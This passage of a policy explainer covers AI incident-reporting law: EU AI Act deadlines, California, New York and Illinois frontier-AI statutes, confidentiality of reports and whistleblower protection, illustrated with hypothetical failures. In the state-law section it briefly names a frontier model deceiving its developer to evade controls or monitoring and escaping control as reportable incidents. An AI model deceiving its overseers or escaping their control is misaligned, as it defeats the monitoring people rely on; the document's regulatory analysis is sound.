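| Accounts, permissions and login tokens | Who or what authorised each action | Almost always, and a valid token could let a reader into the system |

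The details near the top are the most useful to other customers and among the safest to publish. A warning could read: "In version 4.2, the assistant confirms an appointment even if the calendar returns an error. Compare confirmations with the calendar every day until you install version 4.3." This gives the mechanism, the missing safeguard and the affected product, but nothing about the hospital. Investigators needed the more revealing logs to write the warning, but customers can follow it without seeing them.

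Ezell and colleagues recommend a similar division. The report would contain exact versions, harmless settings, basic facts about the tools and a redacted log. Developers and deployers would keep the complete logs and more sensitive documentation, and show them to investigators on request.

This works only if the logs still exist. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and Anthropic and OpenAI both let approved customers arrange for no storage. If an authority notices after six months that one firm has filed nine reports, the logs behind the first few may be gone. The authority would have to ask for the logs to be kept as each report arrives, before it knows which reports will form a pattern.

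### Access for researchers

An authority can show identifiable records to a few researchers instead of trying to make every record safe for everyone to read. The American patient safety rules allow this for projects that the health secretary has approved. The records normally remain confidential after the researchers receive them, and anyone who knowingly or recklessly reveals an identifiable one can be fined. Researchers with this access could merge duplicates, compare each hospital's reports with its number of bookings and check whether a repair worked there.

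Access controls are particularly important for the logs of AI agents, which are hard to make safe by editing. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information even after organisations had replaced identities with codes or combined the data. But the controls also keep out people who might notice what approved researchers missed, and other experts can't easily check the results.

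The findings can also stay confidential, like the records. Ezell and colleagues see too few ways for private analysis to lead to public accountability, and suggest publishing part of the data or regular summaries of trends. In the first invented example, researchers could announce that one of the 20 firms had filed nearly a quarter of all reports. Customers would learn that there may be a problem but not at which firm, so the other 19 would also come under suspicion.

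## Which AI failures must be reported by law, by whom and how soon?

The law rarely requires anyone to report AI failures, and without reports an authority cannot notice that one firm has had nine. Wei and Heim found that in July 2025 only China and the European Union made companies report incidents involving general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do many tasks. California, New York and Illinois have since passed reporting laws. These state laws apply to the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and mainly cover failures that injure or kill people. The EU's AI Act applies to many more companies, but its main reporting duty covers only certain uses of AI and may not bind anyone until December 2027.

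### Serious incidents under the EU's AI Act

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the law with this year's changes. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
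- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights; or
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" makes the definition fairly broad. If the scheduling assistant loses a patient's booking and her tumour grows as a result, the software has arguably indirectly caused serious harm to her health, even though it played no part in her treatment.

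The software company would still not have to report the tumour case, because the scheduling assistant is probably not a high-risk system. The Act uses two lists to define these systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as choosing job applicants, scoring credit, marking exams, deciding who gets public benefits and dispatching emergency services. Annex I lists product safety laws, and an AI system can be high-risk if it is a product covered by those laws, such as a lift or a toy, or a safety component of one. An assistant that books routine appointments seems to fit neither list. Annex III would cover a system that decided which emergency patients to treat first.

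Even some high-risk systems are largely or wholly exempt from Article 73. The Act leaves cars, trains and aircraft to separate transport laws, so a robotaxi crash in Paris would not require an Article 73 report. Under Article 73, medical device providers have to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because medical device law has its own rules for reporting injuries. The same limit applies to providers of Annex III systems who already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws.

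### Fifteen days, ten days or two

The provider reports to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. That is the national body that supervises AI systems, and for a bank's AI it will usually be the financial regulator. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely, and no later than

- 15 days after becoming aware of most serious incidents;
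- 10 days after becoming aware of an incident in which somebody died; or
- 2 days after becoming aware of a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or of a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach of EU law that harms people in several countries.

After a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link. If it doesn't yet have all the facts, it can send an incomplete report and finish it later.

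The provider must also investigate the incident and correct the fault. It must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. This would prevent a company from quietly replacing the faulty version before an investigator could see what it did. The authority has seven days after being notified to take appropriate measures, and it must notify the European Commission immediately of any serious incident.

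Article 26(5) also requires deployers to monitor high-risk systems in use. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. If it can't reach the provider, it must file the Article 73 report itself.

Suppose that in 2028 a fire service uses an AI system to rank emergency calls. The system ranks a house fire too low, and a resident dies before the fire engines arrive. On 1 March the fire service realises what happened. It tells the provider on 3 March and must also tell the authority. The provider must report as soon as it suspects that its system contributed to the death, and by 13 March at the latest.

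That date is in some doubt because Article 73 counts from when "the provider or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. If the provider's deadline runs from when the fire service knew, the report is due on 11 March. The more natural reading is probably that the deployer's knowledge counts only when the deployer has to file the report, since otherwise a provider could miss a deadline before hearing about the incident.

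Both organisations must contact the authority, so a provider that hides a failure may be exposed by its own customer's report. In the earlier example of a company that cares only about money, this raises *p*, the chance that a hidden failure comes out. Fines also make silence more expensive. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of turnover.

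### When reports go to the AI Office

Regulation 2026/1744, which amended the AI Act in 2026, changed who receives some of these reports. Under the new Article 75, the European Commission's AI Office supervises most AI systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model they run on. It also supervises AI systems that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines. Providers of high-risk systems in either group must report serious incidents to the AI Office within the same time limits.

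For example, a software company that builds a hiring tool on another firm's model reports to a national authority. If the firm that developed the model sells its own hiring tool, it reports to the AI Office. For some systems, providers report to national authorities even when they use their own models. These exceptions include AI in products covered by EU safety laws, AI that protects critical infrastructure and AI for courts.

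The AI Office must promptly pass the relevant information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based, which may not be the country where the harm happened. If the hiring tool unlawfully rejected applicants in Spain and the provider's representative was in Ireland, Article 75 would require the AI Office to inform the Irish authority but not the Spanish one.

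The Spanish authority might still receive a report from the employer that used the tool. The AI Office has exclusive power over a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same group of companies. The employer would therefore inform its national authority while the provider informed the AI Office, and officials would have to combine the two accounts.

### Does Article 73 bind anyone yet?

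The EU's high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the main duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the products that Annex I covers. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, legislators rushed the amending regulation through to beat the original deadline, and it took effect on 27 July 2026. Many of the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were still unfinished at that point.

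The regulation postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. These sections define which systems are high-risk and set the technical requirements for them, along with most of the duties of providers and deployers. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so it still applies from the general starting date of 2 August 2026. It is much less clear whether any company has had to obey it since then.

Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* says the reporting duty in Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026 to providers of high-risk AI in products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. It also says the amendment brought this date forward. The original Act had set August 2027 for these systems and "the corresponding obligations", and the amendment removed that phrase. On this reading, the amendment made some companies start reporting a year earlier,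 although it was intended to give companies more time. Providers of Annex III systems would also have to report, because their original starting date for Article 73 was already August 2026.

But the text also supports the opposite conclusion, that nobody has to report yet. Article 73 applies only to providers of high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk, is in the postponed part of Chapter III. If Article 6 has no legal effect yet, no system is high-risk. The amendment exempts from the delay only the paragraph of Article 6 that requires the Commission to publish guidelines on classification. Legislators could have exempted the rest too if they had wanted Article 73 to operate in the meantime.

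Another date in the Act supports the same reading. Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after selling them, and many would discover incidents this way. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on planning this monitoring. That deadline makes sense if monitoring begins in December 2027, but it would be 13 months late if monitoring began in August 2026.

Supporters of the earlier date can reply that the postponement refers to systems "classified as high-risk" under Article 6, which could mean that the classification already exists and only the duties in Chapter III are delayed. The regulation also postponed a carefully limited part of the Act, and legislators could easily have added Article 73 if they had meant to delay it.

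Neither reading is clearly right, and a court may have to choose. A cautious provider would report now. An authority that fined a provider for staying silent before December 2027 would have to defend a disputed interpretation.

The deployer's duties in Article 26(5) are postponed on either reading. Until December 2027 at the earliest, a fire service that discovers a fatal mistake has no duty under the AI Act to tell the provider or the authority, so the provider may never learn that it has something to report, even if Article 73 already binds it.

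### The Commission's guidance is still a draft

The Act required the Commission to publish guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission presented a draft on 26 September and invited comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published it by early December.

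DLA Piper (2025) reported that industry had widely criticized the definition of a serious incident for using vague or undefined terms. The draft tries to clarify these terms, distinguishes providers' duties from deployers' duties, and explains how Article 73 fits with reporting duties under other EU laws.

The draft guidance's treatment of fundamental rights could greatly affect how many reports authorities receive. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025), the draft limits these reports to significant interference with rights on a large scale. The Act has no such limit. If a hiring tool unlawfully rejected one woman because of her sex, the provider would have to report it on a literal reading of the Act, but probably not under the draft. Both would require a report if the tool rejected thousands of women for that reason.

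The draft's limit would keep authorities from receiving a report about every disputed job application. But providers often can't tell from one case whether a fault is widespread. The first complaint may be the only sign of a fault that affects thousands of people, and a provider that waits for proof that it is widespread may report it late.

### General-purpose models

Article 55 creates a separate duty for providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which are the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers must report relevant information about serious incidents, and possible ways to correct them, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. They must do this "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

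This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the 2026 amendment did not postpone it. The AI Office has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. The duty applies whether or not anyone uses the model for a high-risk purpose, so the developer of the model behind the scheduling assistant could have to report a serious incident even if the software company that built the assistant did not have to. But the developer might well never hear about the incident, because neither the hospital nor the software company has a duty under Article 55 to tell it.

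Article 55 gives no number of days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can choose to sign, sets limits for a first report that run from when the provider learns that its model was involved:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that somebody needs in order to run a copy;
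- 10 days for a death; and
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights.

Companies that sign the code must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show in some other way that it does.

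The Commission has published a form for these reports and, according to act legal, has said that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. That assurance is far weaker than the FAA's promise to pilots, because it does not stop the Commission from using a report for enforcement.

The Commission can also ask for information itself. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had recently had, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. Lawyers still disagree about how far the Act covers unreleased models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

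### Critical safety incidents in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The threshold is ten times the one in the EU's rules on general-purpose models, so California's law covers fewer models.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amended version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, closely follows California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

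Illinois followed with SB 315. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, found that all three states define a "critical safety incident" identically. It means any of four kinds of event:

- somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
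- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury; or
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in particular ways, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

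The definition leaves out many serious failures of ordinary AI products. If the fire service's system ranked a call too low and a resident died, no developer would have to report the death in California, New York or Illinois, because the model would not have escaped anyone's control, deceived its developer or helped to make a weapon. Even if the same fault delayed fire engines across a city and killed 60 people, it might not qualify, because the number of deaths alone does not make an event a critical safety incident.

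### Who reports in the three states, and how soon

New York requires all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents and gives large ones further duties, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. California's law has the same two levels. A developer is "large" if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York first defined large developers by computing power, then adopted California's revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

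In California, a developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York allows 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Reports there go to an office within the Department of Financial Services, which can also make detailed rules.

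Illinois also gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that this period starts when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, even if it isn't certain. The limit falls to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reports go to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

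The shortest deadline is likely to matter most. If a company that operates in all three states discovers a reportable incident on 1 February 2027, it must report to New York by 4 February and to California by 16 February. Once it has written the New York report, it has little reason to delay sending the same facts to California.

The report that New York's law requires can be very short. According to IRMI, a publisher of risk management guidance, it must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of the model. The list doesn't include the exact version of the model or the activity logs, though New York's Department of Financial Services might be able to require more through its rules.

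The state penalties are small for companies of this size. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, compared with $10 million and $30 million in the original act. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue, while the EU's 3% would be $15 million. A developer that expects to lose important customers by filing a report may find the state penalty cheaper.

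Lawyers' summaries of the Illinois law differ on when reporting starts. According to Wilson Sonsini, the governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and most provisions take effect on 1 January 2027 and a second group later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) puts the date 1 January 2028 at the start of a list of duties that includes incident reports. That date may apply only to the first duty listed, publishing a safety framework, in which case developers must report incidents from 2027.

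### Could these laws change soon?

California decided that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. In August, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the state to strengthen the law after the break-in. The state does not appear to have changed the reporting rules since then. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) was still examining the choices California faced in putting the 2025 law into practice.

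Congress could override all three state laws. In June, a Democrat and a Republican in the House proposed blocking state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, senators were negotiating a bill that would also override state laws, give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Neither proposal appears to have become law by early December 2026, so developers still have to prepare for New York's law to take effect in January.

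### Near misses and ordinary deployers

The three state laws leave out most near misses, because three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report it until someone died or was hurt as a result. A company that has signed the EU's code of practice would have five days to report the same theft if it was serious.

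Only the deception category can apply when nobody has been harmed, and Arnold and Llerena doubt that it will apply often. A developer would have to conclude that the model used deception, that no test was designed to produce that behaviour and that the event showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They point out that a developer may need to investigate to answer these questions, although reports are meant to give the authorities a reason to investigate. They also argue that if companies report only enormous disasters, governments will learn little beyond what was already in the news.

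Arnold and Llerena would have developers report unexpected events, signs of advanced abilities in dangerous fields such as biology, and failures of safety or security, even when no harm results. This would produce many more reports, which a small state office might struggle to read. Their vaguer triggers would also revive the New York governor's objection that companies could not tell what the law required. To address this, they propose keeping most reports brief, letting companies file the less urgent ones periodically, and giving agencies the power to adjust the list as they learn which events matter.

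The EU's definition of a serious incident excludes near misses too, but other parts of the AI Act cover some of them. A deployer must stop using a high-risk system and inform the provider and the authority if it has reason to think that the system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed. A provider that learns of such a risk must investigate it and inform the authority. If a dispatcher noticed in time that the system had ranked a house fire too low, the fire service might have to report the danger even though nobody was hurt. These duties are in the postponed part of the Act, so they will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

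Under the code of practice, a company that reports a serious incident should also include related patterns, such as near misses that may have had the same cause. This could help the AI Office understand how a failure developed, but the office would learn of the near misses only after the harm that earlier reports might have helped prevent.

Ordinary deployers have no duty to report under the three state laws. A hospital that uses a chatbot built on a frontier model is not a frontier developer, so these laws don't require it to report even a serious chatbot failure. New York's law lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, so a nurse or patient could file a report, but only about the same four kinds of event.

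In the EU, a deployer becomes a provider under Article 25 if it changes the purpose of an AI system so that the system becomes high-risk. If the hospital started using its scheduling assistant to decide which emergency patients to treat first, it could take on the provider's duties, including the duty to report serious incidents. As long as the assistant only books routine appointments, none of the rules in this table require anyone to report the forty lost bookings.

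| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Time limit | Recipient | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, or deployers that can't reach the provider | Incidents that lead to any of four serious harms | 15 days; 10 days after a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for some systems | Unclear: 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I |
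| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority, such as the police, for imminent risks | 1 January 2026 |
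| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | The same four kinds | 72 hours | Office within the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | The same four kinds | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Probably 1 January 2027 |

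## Who sees the name once a report has been filed?

When a company reports an AI failure under one of these laws, officials learn the company's name immediately, but the public may never learn it. Whether other agencies, lawmakers and people who request official documents see the name depends on the law.

### Where a report goes in the EU

In the earlier example, a fire service's AI system ranks an emergency call too low and a resident dies. The provider and the fire service must both contact the market surveillance authority, so the authority learns both names. Under Article 73, in Osborne Clarke's text of the amended AI Act, the authority must then notify the Commission, even if it has taken no action itself.

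The provider's name may also reach other countries. If the authority finds that the system breaks the Act's rules and that the problem extends beyond its own borders, it must tell the other member states what it found and what it ordered the provider to do. If the provider doesn't correct the system in time, the authority must restrict or withdraw it and send the other countries enough information to identify the system and its supply chain. Officials there probably wouldn't need to know which fire service had used it.

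When a reported incident breaches fundamental rights, the market surveillance authority must inform the public bodies that enforce those rights. If a hiring tool unlawfully rejects women, for example, it might inform an equality body. Under the amended Article 77, the equality body can ask the authority for any documents under the Act that it needs for its work. If the authority doesn't have them, it must request them from the provider or the deployer where necessary. The equality body could therefore learn which employer used the tool even if the incident report named only the provider.

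Authorities that supervise banks should pass relevant findings to the European Central Bank, and all market surveillance authorities must send competition authorities any information that may interest them. The Commission and member states can also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if an agreement guarantees that those regulators will protect it.

### What Article 78 keeps confidential

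Article 78 requires everyone who applies the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they learn. This includes protecting trade secrets and other confidential business information, as well as inspections, security and legal proceedings. The article doesn't mention companies' names or reputations. A provider could argue that its connection to an unpublished failure is confidential business information, and a journalist could reply that an embarrassing fact is not a trade secret. An official who is unsure will probably withhold the name, because nobody can undo a disclosure and Article 78 doesn't require one.

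Article 78 gives police, border, immigration and asylum authorities extra protection when they use certain high-risk systems. National authorities must consult the deployer before disclosing information they have exchanged in confidence about such a system, if disclosure would endanger public and national security. The article doesn't give hospitals or private employers this right to be consulted.

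Authorities can still issue warnings when reports are confidential. In the fire service example, the authority could warn other fire services that a particular version of the system ranks some house fires too low. The warning would be of little use without the product's name, which would usually reveal the provider, but it could leave out the fire service's name.

Readers might still identify the fire service. The EU's database of high-risk systems has a public section where public bodies register the systems they deploy. A reader could look up which fire services had registered the product and compare the list with local news of fatal fires. Private deployers don't have to register, so the database would be less help in identifying them.

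Article 78 also requires authorities to delete data as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. If an authority deleted its file after closing each case, it could not notice that one firm had filed nine reports over several years. It could avoid this by making the search for repeat failures one of its purposes from the start.

### What a request for documents could obtain

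Under Regulation 1049/2001, EU citizens and residents can ask the Commission for documents it holds. The Commission can refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. It must release any parts of a document that no exception covers.

A request for an incident report would therefore probably fail while an investigation was open. Afterwards, the requester might receive a version without the company's name or the technical details. A request for the number of reports from each country would be more likely to succeed, provided the Commission had already compiled the figures or could easily extract them from a database.

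National law governs requests for reports held by national authorities, so a report might be easier to obtain in one country than in another. Disclosure could discourage people from filing later reports, as Denmark's aviation authority found when freedom of information law forced it to release safety reports in 1997.

### When the AI Office must publish names

Article 75d(4) requires the AI Office to publish certain enforcement decisions, including the names of the parties, the main content and any penalties, while protecting confidential information. For example, if a company sold a hiring tool based on its own model and the AI Office found that the tool broke the Act's rules, the public would learn the company's name.

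The AI Office may also name companies that it has not found in breach. If a company under investigation offers to make changes, the AI Office can end the case by making that promise binding, and it must publish this decision too. It must also adopt a formal decision when it closes a case because it has no grounds to find a breach. On a literal reading of Article 75d(4), it would have to publish that decision as well, so a cleared company would be named. Some companies might welcome this if news of the investigation had already leaked.

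Whether the public learns a name depends on how a legal case ends, not on how much harm the system did. A system can comply with every rule and still contribute to a death, and in that case its provider might never appear in a decision. Most deployers won't appear either, because the AI Office usually has no power over them. National authorities supervise most of the systems that ordinary deployers buy, but Article 75d doesn't require these authorities to publish names.

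The company under investigation may also learn names, because it can inspect the AI Office's file, except for confidential information and officials' internal documents. This could expose a small software company that had given evidence against its supplier. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) recommends that the Commission's draft rules for these cases give stronger protection to third parties who provide information.

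### California and New York keep reports out of public records

In California, developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents confidentially through an online portal, according to the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, exempts these reports from the California Public Records Act. A journalist could not use that act to obtain a nurse's report about a chatbot, but the exemption would not stop the nurse from describing what happened.

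New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended RAISE Act, has similar rules, but they differ in some important details.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who else may receive a report | The legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies | Other government bodies; the office must consider sending it to the attorney general |
| Trade secrets and security risks when sharing | Officials must "strongly consider" them | Officials may consider them |
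| Public-records requests | Reports are exempt | Reports are exempt, including copies passed to other government bodies |
| First annual summary, anonymised and aggregated | Due from 1 January 2027 | Due from 1 January 2028, with any recommended changes to the law |
| If a company follows an approved federal reporting rule instead | The state need not receive the report | The company must send the state a copy |

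Officials in both states can choose whether to share a report. CalMatters (2025) notes that even the copies sent to California's lawmakers may omit details that companies describe as trade secrets. If California approved a federal reporting rule that didn't require copies for the state, its officials might not learn which company had failed.

In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must quickly tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The public-records exemptions might not cover that warning, because they apply to reports submitted to the designated state office. Other exceptions for police records might still keep it secret.

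The annual summaries will be hard to make anonymous because so few companies are involved. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers under California's law in January 2026. If they were the only two, each would know that any developer's report it had not filed came from the other. Even with five or six companies, a short description of an unusual failure could reveal which one was involved. The state could prevent this by publishing only a count, but then other developers would learn almost nothing about how to avoid the failure.

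California's summary will also cover only incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. If it did not review the nurse's report, the incident might not even appear in the total.

A company's name could still become public through enforcement. In both states, the attorney general can seek penalties from a large developer that fails to report an incident. A lawsuit would normally name the developer, much as a published decision by the AI Office would.

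### No counts or lessons yet

As of early December 2026, neither state nor the AI Office appears to have published counts of the reports received under these laws, or any lessons from them. California's register of agency reports lists the first summary as due on 1 January 2027 (*Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*).

California has publicly discussed one event, the Hugging Face break-in, but only to explain why the law did not cover it. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the break-in fell below the reporting threshold. The companies had already disclosed the break-in, so the state's answer revealed nothing from confidential reports.

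Companies' own publications fill only part of the gap. According to a report cited by CalMatters, only three of 13 companies studied by a Stanford University group regularly reported incidents. Many governments have no established system either. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It used public information, so it may have missed confidential schemes.

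Ziosi presents SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for future policy. Confidential reports can give officials some of that evidence, but other developers can't fix a similar fault unless someone tells them about it. New York's office can include in its annual report any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. It could explain, without naming the developer, how a model had avoided monitoring and which safeguard would have stopped it.

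An annual report could still arrive too late. If a developer reported a failure in February, its competitors might not read about it until the following January. ASRS, by contrast, issues separate alerts about urgent hazards. The reporting rules in California and New York don't require officials to send such warnings to other developers.

### Does a company gain anything by reporting?

None of these laws offers companies the protection from penalties that the FAA gives pilots who report to ASRS. In the EU, an authority can open an investigation because of a provider's own report and fine the provider for any breach it finds. But when authorities set the fine, Article 99 requires them to consider whether the company reported the breach itself. Self-reporting may reduce the fine, though the company can't know in advance by how much.

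The AI Office may use information it collects through its investigations only for the purposes of the AI Act. This limits how the information can be used in unrelated cases, but the Office can still use it to fine the company under the Act.

California and New York penalise large developers for failing to report, but their reporting rules offer no leniency to developers that do report. Both states do make early reporting less risky. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk does not cover statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. A developer can also amend an incident report when it learns more. New York has the same two rules.

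New York's law also gives private individuals no right to sue over violations of it. Someone injured in an incident could still sue under other laws, and having filed a report would not protect the company from that claim.

The main benefit for companies is therefore secrecy. It reduces the cost of reporting, *D* in the earlier calculation, because customers are less likely to find out. But *D* still includes the risk that the report leads to an investigation. That risk may be modest in California. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make companies change their behaviour, and the attorney general has no clear mandate to act unless a company has broken the law.

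### Protection for employees who report

If a company hides a failure, an employee may be the only person who can name the company to the authorities. California bans retaliation against employees who report a violation of the law to a government agency, if they have reasonable cause to believe it happened. The ban protects an employee who reveals that a developer failed to report a critical safety incident.

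SB 53 adds protection for "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no law. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem, but the list does not include journalists. The law also exempts these employees' reports from public-records requests.

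SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. An employee can use it if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the law protects her from retaliation only if she also has reasonable cause for that belief. If managers identified her and a court found her concern honest but unreasonable, she might have no claim under SB 53.

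The Institute for Law & AI identifies other weaknesses in the law. California's protection leaves out contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test the safety of their models. The threshold for a catastrophic risk is also so high that a covered employee who warned of 49 deaths might not be protected if the company had broken no law. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. A lawsuit by the employee may be a stronger deterrent, because she can seek damages and the law shifts the burden of proof towards the employer.

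According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final version of New York's law dropped the whistleblower protections in earlier drafts. This matters less than it seems, because New York's general employment law is already broader than California's. It covers contractors as well as employees, and protects people who report a substantial danger to public health or safety, even if only one person is at risk.

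In the EU, Article 87 of the AI Act applies the general whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive requires those who receive reports to keep the reporter's identity confidential, and it protects contractors as well as employees. It also covers relatives who might suffer retaliation, for example because they work for the same company. But an employee who reports a failure that broke no rule may not be covered, because the directive protects reports of breaches.

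These provisions do little for the clerk who noticed the lost bookings. SB 53's additional protections apply to employees of frontier developers, and her hospital is not one. In the EU, the scheduling assistant probably isn't a high-risk system, so its failure might not breach the AI Act. She would have to rely on general employment law or, in the United States, on the patient safety law that protects staff who report to a patient safety organisation.

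## Why do failures of AI tools used inside companies rarely reach any record?

An in-house tool is an AI system that a company buys or builds for only its own staff to use. When one fails, there may be nobody outside the company to complain, whereas the hospital clerk can point to patients who missed their scans. These failures are probably common, judging by the SHL survey, which found that employers had asked some of the workers replaced by AI to come back.

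### Three hundred wrong payments

In a hypothetical case, a Belgian furniture maker with a branch in California builds a finance agent on a language model that it rents from an AI developer. The agent reads invoices, looks up each supplier's bank details and makes the payment. One night in 2028, after somebody re-sorts the supplier list, it pays 300 invoices worth €900,000 into the wrong suppliers' accounts. The next morning, a timber merchant calls to ask why it was paid for another supplier's varnish. Staff switch off the agent and, with the recipients' help, recover all the money within a week.

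The furniture maker is both provider and deployer, because it built the agent for itself. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts any function that does not perform as intended as a malfunction, so this failure qualifies. But providers have to report only serious incidents involving high-risk systems, and this case fails both tests. Paying invoices is not among the high-risk uses in finance, which include scoring people's credit. Nobody was hurt, so the only possible serious harm is to property.

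Under the draft guidance, damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its purpose. Whether the owner can restore it also matters, and the guidance suggests that the loss should exceed 5% of the purchase price. These tests suit physical property better than money, and the furniture maker has recovered its money. Even if it had lost the €900,000 permanently, Article 73 would not apply, because the agent is not high-risk.

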